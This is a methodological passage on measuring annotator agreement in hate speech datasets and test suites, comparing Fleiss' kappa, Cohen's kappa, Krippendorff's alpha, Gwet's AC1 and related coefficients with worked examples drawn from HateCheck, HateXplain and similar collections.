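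For this reason, dataset makers should calculate kappa on every item that annotators labelled, before removing any. A value calculated after filtering depends on the filter as well as on the annotators. Röttger and colleagues calculated kappa before filtering HateCheck and obtained 0.93 on all 3,901 cases. Removing the 22 cases that failed the agreement rule first would have raised it by about 0.01 at most. Other test suites have measured agreement on selected or repaired items. *SGHateCheck* (2024) did so after excluding ambiguous cases, *Hatemoji* (2021) after replacing 119 cases, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) on a subset of unanimous cases as well as on its fuller set.

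### Different annotators for different items

Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of votes for each label on each post, so the five people who label one post can differ from the five who label another. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 cases to each of ten annotators, so that every case received exactly five votes. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used pools of 54 and 37 people for its two annotation tasks, with three people labelling each message, and reported a kappa of 0.63 on whether messages were hateful.

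Fleiss' kappa allows different annotators to label different items, but it assumes they are assigned at random, and the formula does not check this. Suppose five strict annotators label one half of a dataset and call every post hateful, while five lenient ones label the other half and call every post non-hateful. Every item is unanimous and the labels split evenly, so kappa is 1, even though each label depends entirely on which team read the post. Random assignment prevents this because strict and lenient annotators then label some of the same posts, and their differences appear as disagreement.

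Fleiss' kappa requires every item to have the same number of votes, and at least two, but the annotators can differ from item to item. Kappa is based on agreement between pairs of votes, so adding annotators does not in itself lower it, whereas the share of unanimous items falls with each extra vote. If each annotator independently gives an item's usual label 90% of the time, any two agree 82% of the time, regardless of the number of annotators. All of them agree on 82% of items when there are two annotators and on 59% when there are five. Comparisons of datasets by their share of unanimous items should therefore take the number of votes per item into account.

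### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

Several other coefficients have the same form as Fleiss' kappa and the same observed agreement, and differ only in how they calculate expected agreement. Two older ones, Scott's pi (1955) and Cohen's kappa (1960), apply to exactly two annotators. Scott's pi uses the label shares in both annotators' pooled votes, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own shares. If one annotator calls 70% of posts hateful and the other 30%, expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for Scott's pi and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for Cohen's kappa.

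Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more than two annotators. Artstein and Poesio blame this "unfortunate choice of name" for much later confusion, and they call the coefficient multi-pi in their survey. Cohen's kappa can also be extended to several annotators, but calculating that version requires knowing who cast each vote, which the table of the ten posts does not show.

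Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi can differ enough to matter. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and agree on 60. If each calls 50 posts hateful, both coefficients are 0.20. If instead all 40 disagreements run the same way, so that one annotator calls 70 posts hateful and the other 30, Scott's pi is still 0.20 but Cohen's kappa rises to 0.31. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that a reliability coefficient should not rise when one annotator is systematically stricter than the other. Artstein and Poesio find the complaint overstated, because observed and expected agreement come from the same votes and so do not vary independently. In their account, Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance between these two particular annotators, and Scott's pi for that expected between any two annotators.

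Creators of a hate speech dataset usually want to know whether other annotators with the same instructions would have produced the same labels, which favours a coefficient that pools the annotators' label shares, such as Fleiss' kappa. Cohen's kappa suits a comparison of two specific parties, such as a model and the expert it is meant to replace. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* recommends first testing whether two annotators use the labels in similar proportions. The test is useful because it reveals when one annotator is stricter than the other, but pooled coefficients do not require similar proportions. Artstein and Poesio call the belief that they do a misconception.

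### Krippendorff's alpha

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the expected disagreement. For the ten posts, *D*ₒ is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. To find *D*ₑ, we again draw two votes from the bag, but without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is 2 × 27 × 23 / (50 × 49) = 0.507, so alpha is 1 − 0.18 / 0.507 = 0.645.

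When no votes are missing and the labels have no order, Krippendorff's alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by (1 − κ) divided by the total number of votes. The difference is 0.007 with 50 votes and a few millionths with HateCheck's 19,505 votes, so the two coefficients are nearly equal for large datasets.

Alpha's main advantage is that it accepts items with different numbers of votes. Each item contributes in proportion to its number of votes, and items with a single vote are excluded because there is no second vote to compare. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate 12 items, and seven of the 48 possible votes are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only vote on its item, so 40 enter the calculation.

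Alpha can be calculated whatever the reason for the missing votes, but the result is only trustworthy if they are missing by accident. Suppose the one annotator who voted "non-hateful" on the fourth of the ten posts had skipped it as too difficult. With the other 49 votes unchanged, alpha would rise from 0.645 to 0.72. If people tend to skip the posts on which they would have dissented, missing votes raise agreement much as excluding items does. Dataset makers who use alpha because it allows missing votes should therefore check which items lack them.

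Alpha can also take account of ordered labels. Fleiss' kappa treats a split between "normal" and "hate speech" the same as one between "offensive" and "hate speech". Alpha weights each kind of disagreement by a distance, which the dataset makers choose to fit the labels. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five observers rated the impression that 40 newspaper articles gave of a political candidate, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks, because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

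For ranked labels, the distance between two labels is the number of votes on both of them and on any labels between, minus half the votes on the two themselves, all squared. If 60 of 100 votes are "normal", 30 are "offensive" and 10 are "hate speech", the distance is (100 − 35)² = 4,225 between "normal" and "hate speech", (90 − 45)² = 2,025 between "normal" and "offensive", and (40 − 20)² = 400 between "offensive" and "hate speech". A disagreement between "offensive" and "hate speech" therefore counts about a tenth as much as one between "normal" and "hate speech". This is awkward in a hate speech dataset, where the labels are often meant to separate offensive speech from hateful speech.

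It is also doubtful that these labels form a scale. Under a definition based on protected groups, a mild slight against a religion is hate speech, while a vicious attack on one person for reasons unrelated to any protected group is only offensive. The ranked version of alpha suits degrees of toxicity, but the unordered version is safer for categories that differ in kind. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different values of alpha on the same votes, so a report of alpha should name the distance used.

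### Randolph's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Randolph's free-marginal kappa assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. With two labels, expected agreement is therefore always 0.5, and the ten posts score (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. The measure extends an older coefficient, S, to many annotators. Hayes and Krippendorff count at least five reinventions of S. Defenders of free-marginal kappa argue that equal shares are the best guess when one doesn't know beforehand how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio answer that one can estimate the shares from the votes afterwards. Their argument is convincing for collected datasets. In a test suite, though, the designers decide how many items are hateful, and a fixed baseline at least keeps that choice from affecting the coefficient.

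The weakness of assuming equal shares is that offering a label nobody uses raises the coefficient. If annotators of the ten posts could also choose "unsure" but none did, Randolph's expected agreement would fall to one third and his coefficient would rise to 0.73, while Fleiss' kappa and alpha would not change.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 because kappa can be low, or even negative, when one label is rare and annotators nearly always agree. He reasons that chance agreement requires at least one annotator to guess, and that annotators guess on only some items. With two labels, a guess matches the other annotator's vote half the time. Gwet uses 4*p*(1 − *p*) as the probability that someone guesses, where *p* is the share of "hateful" votes. This probability is 1 if the votes split evenly and 0 if they are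 all the same. Expected agreement is half of it, 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *q* labels, expected agreement is Σₖ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / (*q* − 1).

For the ten posts, this gives a chance agreement of 0.4968 and an AC1 of 0.642. However, the implied probability of a guess is 4 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.99, although the annotators were unanimous on six of the ten posts. An even split between labels may mean that people are guessing or that half the posts are hateful, and AC1's formula cannot distinguish the two. Adding an unused "unsure" label also raises AC1 to 0.76, a larger increase than for Randolph's kappa. AC1 is useful next to kappa when labels are very unbalanced, as a check on whether a low kappa comes from the imbalance, but it is hard to defend as the only coefficient in a report.

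| Coefficient | Where the expected level comes from | Ten posts | With an unused third label | Use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Label shares in all votes | 0.638 | 0.638 | Equal numbers of votes, unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same shares, with a small-sample correction | 0.645 | 0.645 | Missing votes or ordered labels |
| Randolph's kappa | Equal shares for every label | 0.640 | 0.730 | Test suites whose authors chose the mix of labels |
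| Gwet's AC1 | An estimate of how often annotators guess | 0.642 | 0.761 | A check beside kappa when one label is rare |
| Scott's pi | Label shares in both annotators' votes | Two annotators only | Two annotators only | Any two interchangeable annotators |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label shares | Needs to know who voted | Needs to know who voted | Two particular annotators |

The four values for the ten posts are nearly identical because the votes split almost evenly between the two labels. The choice of coefficient makes little difference on such data, but it matters more as one label becomes more common than the other.

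### A confidence interval by resampling items

Ten posts are a small sample, and ten others from the same source would have given a different kappa. A confidence interval shows how much kappa could vary between such samples. The bootstrap estimates this interval by drawing new samples from the ten posts, without needing a theory about how kappa varies.

1. Draw ten posts at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw, and keep all five votes of every post drawn. Some posts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
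2. Recalculate the label shares, expected agreement and kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat this many times. Hayes and Krippendorff find that little is gained beyond 10,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

One such draw might leave out the second and fifth posts and take the first and sixth twice. The "hateful" votes are then 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an observed agreement of 0.80, an expected agreement of 0.501 and a kappa of 0.60. Kappa tends to be higher in the roughly 35% of draws that leave out the sixth post, whose votes split three to two. The whole set of draws gives an interval from roughly 0.25 to 0.9, so ten posts are far too few to estimate reliably how well these annotators agree.

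A formula can replace the repetitions. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, assigns each item the value (*P*ᵢ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ) − 2(1 − κ)(*e*ᵢ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *e*ᵢ = Σₖ *p*ₖ*r*ᵢₖ/*r*. The average of these values is kappa, and their variance divided by *n* is the variance of kappa. For the ten posts, the standard error is 0.155, and the 95% confidence interval, using Student's t-distribution, is 0.29 to 0.99.

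Many software packages use an older formula, which Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979. On the ten posts it gives a standard error of only 0.10, because it assumes that annotators agree no more often than chance predicts. It can be used to test whether kappa differs from zero, which is rarely in doubt, but not to estimate the precision of a kappa of 0.64. Gwet tested this formula and his own on simulated data with a true kappa of 0.56. The 95% intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value in 60% of samples of ten items and 56% of samples of 50, compared with 93% and 95% for Gwet's.

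The width of the interval also depends on which unit one resamples. Hayes and Krippendorff's software for alpha draws individual pairs of votes instead of whole items. But the ten pairs on one post are not independent, because they share the same text and the same five people. On the ten posts, the standard error of observed agreement is 0.038 if the 100 pairs are treated as independent and 0.076 if the posts are the units. Intervals from resampled pairs are therefore likely to be too narrow. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) offers another method, along with an open-source R package that accepts missing votes.

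### Items that share a template

In a test suite, even whole items may be too small a unit to treat as independent. If annotators find a template's wording confusing, they are likely to have trouble with it whichever target group fills the slot, so seven items built from that template provide hardly more information than one.

As an extreme case, suppose each of the ten posts is a template filled in with seven different group names, and all seven versions receive identical votes. Kappa for the resulting 70 items is still 0.64, but the standard error from Gwet's formula falls from 0.155 to 0.056, and the confidence interval shrinks to between 0.53 and 0.75. The added precision is false because the repeated votes add no information about the annotators.

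The remedy is to resample templates with replacement. Each time a template is drawn, all its items enter the new set with their votes. A sentence written without a template counts as a template with one item. HateCheck has 460 templates, which produced 3,495 cases, and 406 individually written sentences, so each resample would draw 866 units from these 866.

Resampling templates instead of items changes the confidence interval more when votes within a template are similar, and in HateCheck they may not be very similar. Röttger and colleagues removed the whole template of each failing case, which removed about eight cases per failure. An average template has 7.6 cases, so most of the failures probably came from different templates, each with one failing case among several good ones. Resampling templates is still the better choice, because it gives about the same interval as resampling items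 if votes within a template are unrelated, and a wider, more accurate one if they are related.

### What the interval refers to

An interval of this kind is used to generalise to other items from the same source. If annotators have labelled every item in a dataset, its kappa has no sampling error, and the interval matters only to someone who plans to collect or write more items in the same way. Someone who labels a subset to check a larger collection has to draw the subset at random, or the interval does not apply to the rest.

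Resampling items also leaves the annotators fixed. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual variance formulas ignore the extra variation that comes from the choice of annotators. HateCheck's ten annotators could give a very narrow interval over 3,901 cases, and ten others might still produce a kappa outside it. A simple check is to leave out each annotator in turn and recalculate agreement, using alpha because items then have unequal numbers of votes. If the value jumps when one person is left out, the dataset's makers should look at that person's votes before they report a single figure for the group.

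## Reading a kappa value

Röttger and colleagues describe HateCheck's kappa of 0.93 as "almost perfect" agreement. The phrase comes from a paper on medical diagnosis whose scale researchers in many fields apply to their kappa values.

### Verbal scales and thresholds

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.21 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. To describe such values consistently, Landis and Koch proposed the scale in the second column below. The third column shows Altman's 1991 adaptation.

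| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Agreement between the two neurologists was therefore "fair", even though they gave most of their patients different diagnoses. Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them only as benchmarks for discussing this example. They don't claim that passing any cut-off makes data good enough for a particular purpose. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, which prints the two scales side by side, likewise says that how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for.

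Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and to discard the rest. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he explains that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. His thresholds are conventions, as is Landis and Koch's scale, but they limit how researchers should use the data, while the scale gives almost every value a favorable-sounding label. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal on large datasets, so the thresholds can be applied to either.

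The same value can look quite different under the two systems. *SGHateCheck*, a test suite in four languages of Singapore, reports an alpha of 0.672 for Tamil and 0.682 for Mandarin and describes both as acceptable. Both are "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but barely high enough for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. HateXplain's alpha of 0.46 is "moderate" on the scale but too low even for tentative conclusions under the rule. Neither verdict suits a descriptive project, because disagreement is what its makers want to record.

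### How rare labels lower kappa

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and agree on 90 of them. Their kappa depends on how many of the votes are "hateful".

| Share of "hateful" votes | Posts both call hateful | Posts they split on | Posts both call non-hateful | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
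| 5% | 0 | 10 | 90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so the same observed disagreement gives a lower kappa when hateful votes are rare. If two annotators disagree on 10 of 100 posts and half of all votes are hateful, random labelling would produce 50 disagreements, and kappa is 0.80. If 10% of votes are hateful, random labelling would produce only 18, and kappa is 0.44. At 5%, it would produce 9.5, so the annotators do slightly worse than chance and kappa is −0.05.

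The effect appears in real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Both said "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and Cohen's kappa was 0.18. In the paper, rearranging the 53 agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" without changing the disagreements raised kappa to 0.77.

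Simulated curves in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* show that the drop in kappa becomes noticeable once one label makes up more than about 60% of the items. Most datasets of real posts are more imbalanced than that unless their creators searched for hateful material.

### Whether this is a defect

Statisticians have called this result a paradox since at least 1990, because annotators who agree nine times out of ten can receive a kappa near zero. The critics' best argument is that kappa can change when the annotators' skill does not. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of posts correctly, whether hateful or not, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of posts, whatever the share of hateful posts. Kappa is 0.81 if half the posts are hateful, 0.61 if a tenth are and 0.45 if a twentieth are. The annotators are equally good in all three cases, so kappa evidently does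 not measure how good they are.

Gwet's AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates, but this can hide disagreement about the rarer label. In the bottom row of the table, AC1 is 0.89 although the annotators never agreed that a post was hateful. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar scenario, where all the agreement falls on one label. Kappa is negative there, while AC1 nearly equals the raw percentage.

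The people who build hate speech datasets mostly want to find the hateful posts, and kappa's fall when hate is rare is informative for that purpose. In 1,000 posts of which 50 are hateful, the two annotators who are right 95% of the time would each find about 47 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag about 47 of the others, so half of their "hateful" votes would be mistakes. If the posts were evenly split, only one such vote in 20 would be a mistake. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, but their "hateful" labels are less trustworthy when hate is rare, and kappa reflects that.

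Kappa is therefore best read as a property of a set of labels on a particular mix of posts. It is a poor measure of annotators, and a value from one mix doesn't apply to another. Adding likely hateful posts to a sample usually raises kappa without improving anyone's judgement, and the resulting value overstates agreement on ordinary posts. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering kappa beside the raw percentage of agreement, the highest kappa attainable with the given label totals, and a version adjusted for prevalence and bias. With two labels, the adjusted version equals free-marginal kappa.

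### Values that datasets report

The table below compares test suites with collected datasets. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) adapted HateCheck to Hindi and had two doctoral students with experience of hate speech research check the cases. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) collected Mexican Spanish video clips from YouTube and gave each to two of 16 annotators. The figures for the other collected datasets come from *SGHateCheck* and from Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), who summarise the datasets they trained models on in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*.

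| Data | Value | Coefficient | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test suites** | | | |
| HateCheckHIn, written Hindi cases | 0.95 | Fleiss' kappa | Hateful or not |
| HateCheck, written English cases | 0.93 | Fleiss' kappa | Hateful or not |
| *SEAHateCheck*, template cases in four languages | 0.85 | Fleiss' kappa | Hateful, non-hateful, nonsensical |
| *SEAHateCheck*, cases written by a language model | 0.80 | Fleiss' kappa | Hateful, non-hateful, nonsensical |
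| *SGHateCheck*, template cases in four languages | 0.67 to 0.82 | Krippendorff's alpha | Hateful, non-hateful, nonsensical |
| *GPT-HateCheck*, model-written cases | 0.63 | Fleiss' kappa | Hateful or not, from a five-point scale |
| *GPT-HateCheck*, whether a case fits its intended test | 0.05 | Fleiss' kappa | Yes or no |
| **Collected datasets** | | | |
| Spanish tweets (2019) | 0.89 | Cohen's kappa | Hateful or not |
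| Malay tweets (2023) | 0.85 | Fleiss' kappa | Hateful or not |
| English tweets (2016) | 0.84 | Cohen's kappa | Racism, sexism, both, neither |
| Chinese posts (2022) | 0.82 | Fleiss' kappa | Offensive or not |
| HateXplain (2021) | 0.46 | Krippendorff's alpha | Hateful, offensive, normal |
| Italian tweets (2018), experts | 0.45 | Cohen's kappa | Several attributes, including hate speech |
| Italian tweets (2018), crowdworkers | 0.38 | Krippendorff's alpha | Several attributes, including hate speech |
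| MexHat (2026) | 0.42 | Linear kappa | Hateful, offensive, neither |
| Portuguese tweets (2019) | 0.17 | Cohen's kappa | Hateful or not |

The posts containing reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, another 2026 collection, would fall near the bottom of the scale, since kappa among their annotators was at most 0.33 on every question.

### Why written cases usually score higher

Test suites use sentences chosen to make the label clear. HateCheck's cases average about nine words and can be labelled without knowing the speaker or the conversation. Suites also include plenty of both hateful and non-hateful cases by design, so rare labels do not lower their kappa much.

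The meaning of a real post may depend on a thread, a news event or a tone of voice, and some posts have no single correct reading. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that disagreement over such texts reflects a true property of the text and should not count as measurement error. On that view, part of the gap between HateCheck's agreement score of 0.93 and HateXplain's 0.46 comes from ambiguity in online speech that HateCheck was designed to exclude.

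*SEAHateCheck* offers the closest comparison of two kinds of material, because native speakers judged both with the same three labels. Kappa was 0.85 on cases made from templates and 0.80 on cases that a language model wrote in a looser, more colloquial style. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be noise, because the second value is based on only 100 cases per language.

Four collected datasets in the table reach 0.8 or more, and the labelling method probably explains much of the agreement in three of them. For the English tweets, the researchers labelled the posts and a student then reviewed their labels, so the second judgement wasn't independent of the first. For the Chinese posts, a program suggested labels and three annotators corrected them, so all three began from the same suggestion. For the Malay set, an initial group labelled 300 tweets, which the researchers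 used to select and train the three main annotators. Crowdworkers reached 0.89 on the Spanish set, and its summary doesn't explain why agreement was so high.

Annotators can also disagree with the labels of test cases written for a dataset. For *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger and colleagues had native speakers write 36,582 cases in ten languages and three crowdworkers check each one. At least two of the three rejected the gold label on 0.73% of cases in Italian and 21.22% in French. The cases follow the same design in both languages, so the difference must come from the annotators, the wording or both.

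### Why the values cannot be ranked

A higher position in the table doesn't mean better annotators or better labels, because the coefficients, the mixes of labels and the labels themselves all differ. The neurologists' data show how much the choice of labels matters. For the Winnipeg patients, Cohen's kappa was 0.21 with four classes. Merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises it to 0.41, without either doctor changing a diagnosis.

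MexHat reports a kappa of 0.416 for its three main labels and 0.514 when the hateful clips are divided into three kinds, though finer labels normally lower agreement. The likely cause is the "linear" kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the labels' positions in a list. Annotators most often disagreed between "no negative content" and "offensive", which are neighbours. Adding three kinds of hate speech lengthens the list, so a disagreement between neighbours counts for less relative to the disagreement expected by chance. But racism, sexism and "other" have no natural order, so the increase is probably an artefact.

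Two datasets can also have different agreement scores because their mix of labels differs, even if their annotators agreed equally often. In *SGHateCheck*, three people judged each Singlish and Malay case, and the published counts of unanimous and two-to-one votes imply that 94% of annotator pairs agreed in both languages. Alpha was 0.800 for Singlish and 0.817 for Malay. Nearly four in five Singlish cases are hateful, compared with about seven in ten Malay cases, which would make alpha lower for Singlish.

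Even a careful report sometimes leaves it unclear whether items were filtered before agreement was calculated. *SGHateCheck* reports removing ambiguous cases before calculating alpha. That cannot be right for Tamil, where each case had only two votes. Removing every split would have left only unanimous cases, and alpha would be exactly 1, so the reported 0.672 must include the splits.

Comparisons of kappa are sound when the items and labels stay fixed and only one thing changes. The experiment in which detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 on the same 200 posts meets this condition. HateCheck's 0.93 and MexHat's 0.42 don't meet it, so comparing them gives little indication of which team worked more carefully.

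### What 0.93 means in HateCheck

Kappa is easier to picture when converted back into a percentage. Observed agreement equals expected agreement plus kappa times (1 − expected agreement). Of HateCheck's 3,901 cases, 68.2% are hateful, and nearly all votes matched the gold labels, so the votes must have split in about the same proportions.

1. Expected agreement is 0.682² + 0.318² = 0.566.
2. The distance from there to perfect agreement is 0.434.
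3. Observed agreement is 0.566 + 0.93 × 0.434 = 0.970.

Two annotators who judged the same case gave it the same label about 97% of the time. If all ten were equally careful, each departed from the usual label on about 1.5% of cases, or 30 of the 2,000 they each read. That is impressive for trained people with a clear definition, even on sentences written to be clear.

The same arithmetic gives a rough count of the cases that passed the agreement rule despite a dissenting vote. Three per cent of pairs disagreeing corresponds to around 300 dissenting votes in 19,505. The 22 cases that failed the rule can account for only a few dozen of these, so roughly 250 other cases must have passed with four votes out of five.

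Kappa for *GPT-HateCheck* can be calculated from the published share of unanimous cases. All three annotators agreed on whether a message was hateful in 72.3% of cases, so 82% of pairs agreed, against about 50% expected by chance. On whether a message suited the test it was written for, unanimity was 49.3% and pairwise agreement 66%. Because most answers were "yes", about 64% agreement was expected by chance, so the annotators' "no" votes fell on different messages almost at random.

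### Agreement on each label

An overall kappa can be fairly high even when annotators can't reliably make the most important distinction, between offensive and hateful posts. Suppose two people label 100 posts as normal, offensive or hateful. They agree that 60 are normal. Of the other 40, they both label 10 offensive and 10 hateful, and they split between the two labels on the remaining 20. Observed agreement is 0.80, expected agreement is 0.44 and kappa is 0.64, which is often described as "substantial". Yet they agree on only half of the 40 hostile posts, the same rate we would expect if they chose between "offensive" and "hateful" at random.

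*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating kappa for each category by treating one label as "yes" and all the others as "no". In the example, this gives 1.00 for "normal" and 0.38 for "hateful". With only two labels this doesn't help, because both values always equal the overall kappa. A better figure then is the chance that a second annotator chooses "hateful" given that the first one did. For the annotators who agreed on 90 of 100 posts, this chance is 90% when half the votes are hateful, 50% when a tenth are and zero when a twentieth are.

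Counts of disagreements between particular labels are worth checking. In MexHat, annotators disagreed more often over whether a clip contained anything negative at all than over whether it was offensive or hateful. A clearer definition of protected groups would not have settled the more common disagreement.

### Agreement on each target group

Landis and Koch set out a statistical test of whether the neurologists agreed equally well about the two groups of patients. Dataset makers can likewise check whether annotators agree equally well about posts that attack different groups. A single kappa for the whole dataset would not reveal that annotators understood hostility towards women well but hostility towards disabled people badly.

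HateCheck's overall kappa of 0.93 does not rule out much lower agreement on cases about one of its seven groups. Each group has about 500 cases. If all the disagreement had fallen on one group, annotators would have agreed on only 76% of pairs of votes there, with a kappa of about 0.4, and the overall value would still have been 0.93. There's no sign that this happened, and anyone can check because the votes are public.

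Rare labels lower the kappa for a single group just as they lower any other kappa. If annotators agree on 90% of posts about each of two groups, but half the votes are hateful for one group and a tenth for the other, the values will be 0.80 and 0.44. A reader who saw only these values might conclude that the annotators don't understand the second group. Reports need to give the share of hateful votes, the raw agreement and a confidence interval with each value. The interval is needed because a group with 40 posts can easily get a low kappa by chance.

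### Careless annotators

HateCheck's roughly 300 dissenting votes could have come from ten annotators making 30 mistakes each, or from one annotator getting 15% of 2,000 cases wrong while the other nine made hardly any mistakes. Kappa would be almost the same in both cases, but only the second would call for reviewing an annotator's work. Recalculating agreement with each annotator left out in turn would show which case applies.

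One careless annotator seldom changes a label when five people vote on each item, but the risk is greater when only two do. MexHat assigned clips in batches of about 100 to 250 and labeled a clip "hateful" whenever its two annotators disagreed. An annotator who chose "hateful" too readily would therefore have added wrong labels throughout a batch, however careful the other annotator was.

Low agreement may also occur because many annotators rushed. *GPT-HateCheck* suggests this explanation for its kappa of 0.05, since crowdworkers are paid by the task and may not have read the test descriptions. A doctoral student who judged the messages separately found 88.57% of them suitable, compared with 78.57% by the crowd's majority vote. This supports the suspicion of carelessness, but there was only one expert, and a second might have disagreed. The descriptions may also have been hard to apply.

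### Mistakes that everyone shares

Kappa stays high when all annotators make the same mistake, such as misreading a dialect. HateCheck includes 62 cases of abuse against groups that its definition of hate speech doesn't protect. If all five annotators had wrongly labeled all 62 as hateful, observed agreement would have been just as high, and kappa would still round to 0.93.

Language experts for *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* reviewed the cases where most annotators had rejected the gold label. They found that the annotators had usually misapplied the guidelines, often by labelling abuse of unprotected groups as hateful. The experts were judging cases written by members of their own team, so they may have been readier to blame the annotators. But the guidelines are explicit about unprotected groups, so the finding is credible. When all three annotators made the same mistake, their perfect agreement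 raised any agreement score.

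## Turning votes into labels and handling disputed items

Dataset makers need a rule for turning annotators' votes into decisions. The rule determines each item's label in a collected dataset, or whether to keep an item in a test suite, where items already have labels. The choice of rule matters mostly for split votes, and makers should settle it before they see any. Otherwise they can pick whichever rule produces the labels they expected.

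### What the makers of 135 datasets did

Wang and colleagues recorded how the makers of each dataset in their survey dealt with disagreement.

| Method | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
| Votes from further annotators | 27 |
| Other rules, such as a threshold of "hateful" votes | 12 |
| Discarding disputed items | 9 |
| Meetings | 8 |
| Not applicable | 16 |
| Not reported | 31 |

The counts add up to more than 135 because some datasets combine methods. Five of the nine datasets with discarded items also appear under majority vote. One of them, HateXplain, used the majority label where there was one and dropped the post otherwise.

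The count of nine datasets that lost items to disagreement is probably too low. The survey lists HateCheck and *SGHateCheck* under "not applicable", presumably because their makers had fixed the labels in advance, but both teams removed cases after validation. The 31 datasets with unreported methods are a bigger problem, because their users can't tell whether "hateful" means that two of three annotators thought so, that all of them did, or that one person made the final decision.

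Wang and colleagues object that majority voting assumes every text has a correct label and most annotators will choose it. Both assumptions are fairly safe in a prescriptive project with trained annotators, because the written rule determines the correct label. In a descriptive project, the majority label records only what most annotators thought, so dataset makers who want to preserve the other opinions have to keep all the votes.

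Wang and colleagues prefer meetings, in which annotators explain their votes to each other. Makers of 24 datasets held meetings at some stage, but only ten teams mention using them to improve the guidelines. That seems a waste, since a meeting can reveal that two annotators read the same clause differently, which vote counts don't show. A meeting can also let the most confident person decide the label. Das and colleagues had two annotators discuss every disagreement about the Hindi test cases until they reached a consensus, and the final labels don't show who gave way or why. Makers who hold meetings should keep the votes from before the discussion, because only those are independent.

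### Items without a majority

With two labels and an odd number of votes, one label always has a majority. An item can lack the required majority if the number of votes is even, there are three or more labels, or the rule sets a threshold above a simple majority.

HateXplain has three votes per post and three possible labels. It leaves out the 919 of its 20,148 posts (4.6%) on which all three annotators chose different labels. Random voting would have split 22% of posts this way, so the annotators' votes were far from random.

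These 919 posts lack a majority only because the dataset treats "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" as separate labels. Merging "offensive" with "normal", to separate hate speech from everything else, gives each post two of three votes for "non-hateful". Merging "offensive" with "hate speech" instead gives each post two of three votes for "abusive". Anyone with a two-label task like these could have used all the posts, which is a good reason to publish the votes on dropped items too.

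Dataset makers can break ties by collecting two votes on every item and asking a third annotator only where the two differ. With two possible labels, this gives the same majority label as collecting three votes on every item, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If 80% of annotators would call an item hateful, the first two differ 32% of the time, so such items need 2.32 votes on average instead of three. The third annotator should not know how the others voted, or even that they disagreed.

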